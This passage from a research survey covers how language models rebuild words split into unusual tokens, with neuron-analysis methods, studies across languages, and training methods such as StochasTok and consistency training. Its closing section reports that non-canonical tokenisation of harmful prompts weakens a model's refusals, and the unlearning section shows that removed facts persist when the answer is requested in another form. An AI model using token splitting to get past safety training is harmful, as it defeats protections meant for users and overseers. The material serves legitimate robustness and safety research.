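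Shuffling the labels provides a correction that also accounts for neurons with similar activations. The researcher repeats the whole search many times with the label "Claire" attached to randomly chosen strings, and records the best score each time. A candidate should beat at least 95% of these scores. Each shuffle has to give all contexts of a string the same label. Otherwise, 100 sentences with the same word would count as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

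Restricting the search in advance also helps. Llama 2 rebuilds most split words by Layer 6, so a search for split-token neurons could cover only Layers 1 to 6 and leave out more than 80% of the neurons. But searching for 1,000 words instead of one raises the number of comparisons to 352 million.

### Measuring concentration

A neuron can be invariant and selective but contribute almost nothing to the word's representation. The MLP's output is a sum over neurons, so it is possible to calculate each neuron's share exactly. Let *u* be a direction of length 1 that stands for the word. Neuron *i* adds

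$$s_i=a_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u)$$

along that direction, where a<sub>i</sub> is its activation. Apart from a constant bias, the shares add up to the amount of *u* in the layer's output.

One choice for *u* is the stream vector of " Claire" as one token, taken after the same layer, minus the average vector of other one-token names. The subtraction removes what all names have in common, so a general first-name neuron scores low. The researcher should calculate *u* from contexts that the test does not use.

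The proposed concentration score is the smallest number of neurons that supply 90% of the total positive share. If the positive shares are 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their total is 10 and the first three neurons supply 9, so the score is 3. If the shares of a layer's 11,008 neurons were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the score would be about 3,560. Real activations are more uneven, so a better baseline is the score for another word's direction in the same run. Rotating the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for universal neurons, would show how much of the concentration depends on individual neurons.

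A perfectly selective neuron may still contribute little. Suppose the invented invariant neuron has an activation of 1.7 for " Cl|aire" and its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with *u*. Its share is then 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the positive shares in its layer add up to 40, it supplies about 2% of that total.

Negative shares need a separate total, because they can cancel much of the positive total. Kearney found that some neurons in GPT-2 read a direction and write its opposite, which erases what the stream held in that direction, while others strengthen the direction they read. If the positive shares add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, the layer adds only 2, so three neurons that supply 90% of the positive total may matter less than that percentage suggests.

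Concentration is more informative about split-token neurons than about invariant ones. A split-token neuron should write the direction of " Claire", but an invariant neuron may read that direction and write something else, such as a prediction that a surname will follow. Shares along *u* would miss this indirect effect. Arora and colleagues estimated such effects by multiplying the difference in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in the activation. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. The estimate is quick to compute for every neuron, but it is approximate, so the final test has to change the activations themselves.

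### Removing and copying activations

In an ablation test, the researcher removes a candidate neuron's activation at the word's last piece and measures how far canonicity falls and how much the next-token predictions change. Repeating the test on the one-token form helps to distinguish invariant neurons, whose removal should affect both forms similarly, from split-token neurons, whose removal should affect only the split form. Removing the "aire" neuron should harm "Blaire" as much as "Claire".

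The comparison neurons should come from the same layer as the neuron being tested, and have similar activations on the same input and output directions of similar length. Most neurons picked at random would be almost inactive, so setting them to zero would change almost nothing, and any active neuron would look important by comparison.

The replacement value matters too. Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose on a common scale. If a neuron has activation *a* on one input and *a*′ on a matched partner, then setting it to *v* gives a dose of

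$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2v-a-a'}{a-a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. The invented invariant neuron has activations of 1.7 for " Cl|aire" and 0.2 for " Bl|aire", so setting it to zero on " Cl|aire" gives a dose of −1.27, more than a full swap. The first-name neuron has an activation of 1.4 for both, so the dose is undefined. Setting that neuron to zero might still damage "Claire", even though the neuron doesn't distinguish "Claire" from "Blaire". Swapping in the partner's value leaves the first-name neuron unchanged, so it avoids mistaking that damage for evidence that the neuron distinguishes the two names.

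Patching tests the opposite direction by copying the candidate's activation from a run on " Cl|aire" into a run on " Bl|aire" and measuring whether the late layers move towards " Claire". Even an important neuron may close only a small part of the gap. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, copying a whole MLP layer's output closed at most 28% of the gap when two words had the same last piece, so a fair test compares the neuron's effect with that of its whole layer on the same pair.

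Single neurons can have large effects in other tasks. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activation of one neuron in Layer 18 with its value on the opposite statement removed 53% of the model's preference for the correct answer. In the other three models, replacing two neurons removed 54% to 57%. The researchers first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply, which supports screening neurons by selectivity before intervening on them. But a choice between true and false occurs in far more texts than any one name, so a neuron dedicated to it would be more useful.

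### How redundancy can hide a real effect

A neuron may contribute to a representation even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose three neurons each add 1 unit of the direction of " Claire", and later layers respond fully to 2 units. Removing any one neuron leaves 2 units and changes nothing, but removing two leaves 1 unit and weakens the response. The middle positions of split words partly compensated for one another in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, which is a milder case of the same effect.

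The network may also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour when single attention heads were removed, though the compensation was incomplete and varied from case to case. Part of the compensation came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components, and so have less to erase when that output is gone.

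Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much a test of single components can miss. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, three attention heads help to write the answer. Removing all three changed the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. The researchers then tried to identify the backups. Let E(u) be the size of the effect of removing head *u* from the intact model, and E(u | S) the size of its effect once the set *S* of main heads is gone. Their score is the growth

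$$E(u\mid S)-E(u).$$

Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model placed a backup above a non-backup 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grew when three heads were removed raised this to 94%. In a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

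The same method could reveal backups of a candidate neuron. For each input, it needs two runs per remaining neuron, or about 700,000 runs for all of Llama 2 7B, so the researcher would first have to use the shares described above to select a smaller set of neurons to test.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on when something fails. They find that many later neurons always counteract the main neurons' signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Of the 68 neurons and other directions that passed their test, 52 did this and 16 reinforced the signal. If a neuron adds 1 unit and a later one subtracts 0.4 in response, ablating the first lowers the total by only 0.6. Under either explanation, ablating a single neuron understates its contribution.

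The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined cases where removing a whole group of attention heads changed a model's answer to a question about an image. In 85.5% of these cases in Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could change the answer. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. A compact backup may not exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living things from objects, then searched again and found almost nothing to replace it in any of four models, although the search could have missed a more widely spread backup.

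Much of this evidence concerns attention heads, and none of it tests individual neurons that recognise split words, so how far it applies to them is unknown. A practical test is to remove neurons in groups of increasing size, starting with those that have the largest shares, and to compare each group with an equally large group of matched neurons. If canonicity collapses after the first five neurons are removed, and removing the matched groups does not reduce it, a few neurons represent the word. If it collapses only after 2,000 are removed, the word's representation is spread across the layer, even if a few of those neurons score well on invariance and selectivity.

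## Where the model still behaves differently, and training that narrows the gap

Models recover many split words, but splitting a word still changes their predictions. The size of the change depends on the word, the sentence and the language. Training on text that includes unusual tokenisations reduces the change.

### What one split does to a prediction

Wolf and colleagues measured how the predictions of OLMo-2-7B, a base model, change when a single input token is split in two. They wrote 20 sentences of similar length and structure and tried every way to split one token into two vocabulary entries, for a total of 526 splits. For each split they recorded the target loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a fixed continuation, measured in nats. If the loss rises by 0.11 nats, the continuation's probability falls to e<sup>−0.11</sup>, or about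 90%, of its earlier value.

The median change in loss was +0.11 nats, but a few splits raised it far more. In "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv|er" raised the loss by 4.02 nats, which makes the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that raised the loss, the worst tenth caused a third of the total increase.

Of the 526 splits, 39.2% lowered the loss. A split alters the stream vector, which shifts probability between continuations. The continuation the researchers chose can gain by chance, so a lower loss does not mean that the split helped the model read the text. Rises and falls also partly cancel in the median, so the typical change in either direction is probably larger than 0.11.

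To see how several splits add up, the researchers took 16 of the sentences and split one token after another until each sentence had 20 extra tokens. They did this 50 times per sentence with different random choices. A rise common to all sentences explained 36% of the variance in the change in loss, differences between sentences explained 43%, and the choice of splits explained 21%. Among texts with the same number of extra tokens, the share explained by the sentence grew from 51% at five extra tokens to 75% at 20. In nine sentences, each further split tended to do more damage than the one before. In four it tended to do less, and three showed no clear trend.

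A neuron that looks invariant in two or three sentences may therefore have been tested only in easy ones. The median change also depended on the type of text. With the same filter on positions, it was +0.13 nats in Wikipedia prose and +0.29 nats in Python code. Instruction tuning changed which splits were damaging. OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 kept 30% to 44% of the base model's pattern, while Olmo-3 kept only about 10%.

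### Differences between languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on random non-canonical tokenisations across 27 languages and six tasks. Relative to each model's score with canonical tokenisation, average scores fell by 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Larger Qwen3 models lost less. On questions about a passage, the drop shrank from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% with 14 billion.

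The averages combine very different results across languages. With splits that made the text at most 5% longer, accuracy on science questions fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 86.9% to 86.7% in Chinese, but from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 45.6% to 41.1% in Basque.

Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenisation. They used regressions to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly under a random tokenisation, based on the question's fragmentation and whether the model answered it correctly under the canonical tokenisation. In English, 0.1 extra tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 11%. The effect was nearly as strong in Chinese but only about an eighth as large in Basque and Italian. These regressions compare questions within one language, so they are weak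 evidence that fragmentation explains why random tokenisation lowers accuracy more in Hungarian than in English.

A model can also seem robust because its tokeniser allows few alternative ways to split the text. Qwen3's tokeniser already splits Gujarati into nearly single characters by default, and a typical sentence has only about 13 possible tokenisations, compared with about 10<sup>60</sup> under Gemma 3's tokeniser. Qwen3-8B lost 1.7 points on Gujarati science questions and Gemma-3-12B lost 4.2, but the test was much milder for Qwen3-8B. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

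Random tokenisations also change the models' internal vectors. The researchers used the final vector at a sentence's last token to find that sentence's translation among sentences in another language. Random tokenisations made this search less accurate in all three models, and accuracy fell most for Thai. The test uses whole vectors, so it does not show which neurons responded differently.

### Forgetting a fact in one form only

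The form of the output matters as well as the form of the input, as Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) show in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Ye and colleagues tried to remove facts about 200 well-known people, then asked for the same facts in different forms. In one form, the model had to spell out its answer character by character, so it could not use the tokens whose probability the training had lowered.

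The table shows the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the correct answer before and after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely.

| Form of the question | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 46.1% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 39.5% | 49.0% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Answer spelled out | 42.5% | 36.3% | 14.6% |

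The spelled-out answers fell least, which suggests that the training mostly suppressed certain tokens and left much of the knowledge in place. Tokenisation is only part of the problem, though, because the multiple-choice answers also fell little, and they only require the model to output a letter such as "A". In Mistral 7B, gradient ascent lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 54.8%, but it also lowered it by 41.5% for facts the model was supposed to keep, so most of that drop was general damage.

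Ye and colleagues propose changing the representation of the name instead of the answer. Their method edits one MLP layer so that the vector at the last token of "Stephen King" moves towards the vector for another person. In Llama 3, this lowered the probability of ordinary answers by 71.5% and of spelled-out answers by 28.7%. Both falls are larger than with gradient ascent, but the spelled-out fall is still only 40% of the ordinary one, compared with 34% for gradient ascent. The word-level edit therefore removes more of the knowledge but reduces the dependence on form only slightly. The experiment did not test whether the edit also works when the name in the question is split into pieces.

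### Predicting which splits will fail

The direction that Busigin and Pinter fitted to Llama 2's Layer 2 vectors could be used to predict which split words a model will misread. They ranked split words by canonicity and fitted the direction using the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures. The score of a new split is the dot product of its vector with this direction.

On isolated words, the direction ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). When the researchers placed the words in Wikipedia sentences, recomputed canonicity and fitted a new direction, the AUROC rose to 0.97. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. Directions fitted on isolated words transfer to sentences much less well in deeper layers, where the vector at the last piece contains more information from the context.

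Busigin and Pinter suggest two uses. A system could flag a badly read word before the model finishes its answer, and developers could compare tokenisers by how well a model recovers the words they split. Both would be harder than the test, which left out the middle 60% of splits and so contained no borderline cases. Failures may also be rarer in ordinary text. If 5% of split words fail, and the probe catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest, only about a third of its warnings are correct.

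Canonicity requires a one-token form, so it can't be used to check the probe's predictions for naturally split words. The probe also sums over all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream vector, so its accuracy is not evidence that any single neuron signals success.

### Training on random splits

The most direct remedy is to show the model several tokenisations of the same text during training. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes two older methods and introduces a third. Subword regularisation uses a tokeniser with a learned probability for every vocabulary entry, and samples more probable tokenisations more often. BPE-dropout runs byte-pair encoding but skips some merges at random, so some words stay split into smaller tokens. StochasTok, the new method, starts from the canonical tokens. It picks one at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same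 text, and repeats this a set number of times. At the default rate of 0.1, a text of 100 tokens gets about ten splits. Because StochasTok needs only the existing vocabulary, it also works on models that are already trained.

Sims and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters with and without StochasTok. The two did about equally well on standard language benchmarks, but after the same fine-tuning only the StochasTok model became nearly perfect at tasks that depend on letters. Its continuations also varied less when the same text was tokenised differently. Given six tokenisations of "The chef sighed and put the", it continued with "dish on the table" for five of them, while the ordinary model did so for one.

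In the StochasTok model, each layer also brought the internal vectors of a word's different tokenisations closer together. The ordinary model showed no such trend, although much larger models do rebuild split words without special training. A 50-million-parameter model may be too small, or have seen too little text, to learn this from canonical tokens alone. Sims and colleagues compared whole vectors, so it is unclear whether individual neurons became more invariant or the change was spread over many of them.

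StochasTok cannot produce every tokenisation. It can get from "revolution" to "re|vol|ution" only if "revol" or "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it has to make one of them first. It also favours some tokenisations over others. Suppose a word is already in two pieces, and the first can be split in one way and the second in four. StochasTok is equally likely to choose either piece, so the first piece's only split has a probability of 1/2 and each of the second piece's splits has a probability of 1/8.

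Steger and colleagues therefore compared it with methods that give every tokenisation with the same number of splits an equal chance. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on letter-based word games and tested it on canonical and random tokenisations.

| Tokenisation during fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Change on random splits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 |
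| StochasTok, rate 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| Uniform, same number of splits | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok, rate 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform over all tokenisations | 92.8% | +6.0 |

Fine-tuning with random splits nearly closed the gap, with little downside. However, results on letter games overstate the method's benefit, because finer splits expose the letters that the task is about. This probably explains why a model can do better on random splits than on ordinary tokens.

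Steger and colleagues also tried a training-free version, giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples in its prompt. Accuracy on split word-game questions rose from 72.3% to 80.7% when StochasTok had heavily split the questions in those examples. Gains on ordinary benchmarks were small, and in one case accuracy fell slightly.

The gains were also modest when Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training on 30 varied tokenisations of each question raised accuracy on random tokenisations, averaged over the languages, from 71.8% to 74.8%. Training on 30 identical canonical copies raised it to 73.7%, so almost two thirds of the gain came from repeating the questions. The relative gap between canonical and random tokenisations barely changed with varied tokenisations,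 from 8.5% to 8.6%, but widened to 9.4% with identical copies.

### Why it matters which part of the text is split

A language model learns by predicting tokens, so splitting its training text at random can change both what it reads and what it has to predict. Wolf and colleagues proved that these two changes have different effects on the lowest loss any model could reach.

Start with the text to be predicted. For a text *x*, let q(t | x) be the probability that the tokeniser chooses the token sequence *t*. Let P(t) be the probability that the model gives to this sequence. Adding up P(t) over all tokenisations of *x* gives P(x), the model's probability for the text itself. The probability of one sequence is therefore that of the text times that of the tokenisation given the text, and the loss splits into two parts:

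$$-\log P(t)=-\log P(x)-\log P(t\mid x).$$

The first part depends only on how well the model predicts the text. The second depends on how well it guesses the tokeniser's random choice. Averaged over those choices, the second part can never be lower than the tokeniser's entropy,

$$H(q)=-\sum_t q(t\mid x)\log q(t\mid x),$$

and it reaches this minimum when the model's probabilities P(t | x) equal q(t | x).

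For example, suppose the tokeniser keeps " table" whole half the time and splits it into " ta|ble" the other half. Even if the context makes "table" certain, the model can do no better than give each form a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the tokeniser always keeps " table" whole, the entropy and the lowest possible loss are both zero.

Now suppose the tokeniser splits only the prompt *Z* and leaves the continuation *X* in its canonical form. The random choice does not depend on *X*, so once the text of the prompt is known, its tokenisation adds no information about what follows:

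$$p(X\mid t_Z)=p(X\mid Z).$$

Here t<sub>Z</sub> is the tokenisation of the prompt. A model can give the correct probabilities for every t<sub>Z</sub>, and its average loss then equals the lowest loss in ordinary training. For example, "Paris" is equally likely to follow "The capital of France is" however the tokeniser splits those words.

A model at the minimum still gives the right probability to each text as a whole, so the extra loss in the first case does not necessarily mean that it knows less about language. The practical problem is that the model learns to *write* in unusual pieces. When Wolf and colleagues applied StochasTok to both prompts and answers, OLMo-2-7B produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 5.9% with light splitting and up to 92% with heavier splitting. With splits in the prompt alone, the rate stayed below 0.1%. The proof concerns the best possible model, however,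 so it does not guarantee that a real one can learn to read many tokenisations without getting worse at something else.

### Consistency training

Changing a prompt's tokenisation can also weaken a model's safety training. To make models behave the same under every tokenisation, Wolf and colleagues used consistency training, which needs no correct answers. One copy of the model stays fixed and receives the prompt in its canonical tokenisation. A second copy receives randomly split versions of the same prompt, and training penalises it for differing from the fixed copy. The penalty can measure differences in either the copies' stream vectors or their next-token probabilities along an answer written by the fixed copy. The random splits gave the prompts 3.6 times as many tokens on average.

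Training on next-token probabilities reduced the model's median sensitivity to how text is split into tokens by 73% on new instructions of the kind used in training, and by 34% to 41% on Wikipedia prose, code and school arithmetic. It did not help with typing errors in harmless instructions, where eight random character changes altered the answers as much as they did without the training.

Every version reduced accuracy. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions), with changes in percentage points.

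| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Same method, canonical prompts only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Consistency of next-token probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency of vectors at the prompt's end | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |

Training on canonical prompts alone lowered scores by several points, so much of the loss comes from the extra training and not from the splits. Smaller models lost more: matching the vectors at the end of the prompt lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on GSM8K by 54 points and Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU by 29. Matching them along the answer as well lowered these two models' scores by at most 8 points on either test.

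When training compared next-token probabilities, more tokenisations of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. Llama-3.2-3B lost 7.5 points on GSM8K with the full set of prompts, and 25.9 with an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many tokenisations of each. This fits the proof, since a new tokenisation of the same prompt contains no new information about the answer.

### Closer vectors, different behaviour

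Consistency training on harmless prompts brought OLMo-2-7B's vectors for harmful prompts closer to their canonical counterparts, but the model still failed to refuse nearly as often as before. Wolf and colleagues compared it with a copy trained on a mixture that included harmful prompts. They measured how far the final vector h(t) of a harmful prompt under an unusual tokenisation was from the canonical vector h(t<sub>c</sub>):

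$$\frac{\lVert h(t)-h(t_c)\rVert^2}{\lVert h(t_c)\rVert^2}.$$

They also fitted a linear probe on the untrained model's canonical vectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the trained models.

| Consistency training | Distance | Harmful prompts the probe recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 32% |
| Harmless prompts only | 0.133 | 44% |
| Harmless and harmful prompts | 0.013 | 100% |

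With harmful prompts in the mixture, the rate at which the model failed to refuse fell from 0.400 to 0.020.

Training on harmless prompts did so little partly because it left a sizeable difference from the canonical vector. The distance of 0.133 is a squared length, so the remaining difference is about √0.133, or 36%, as long as the canonical vector, compared with about 11% after training on the mixed prompts. The distance also weights all directions equally, while a behaviour may depend on only a few. The probe results suggest that much of the remaining difference lay along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

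An intervention supports this. The researchers took 80 cases where the untrained model had failed to refuse and added that direction to the stream at Layer 16. The model then refused in 79% of them, whereas adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals. The later layers could still respond to the signal, but the unusual tokenisation had kept it from reaching them.
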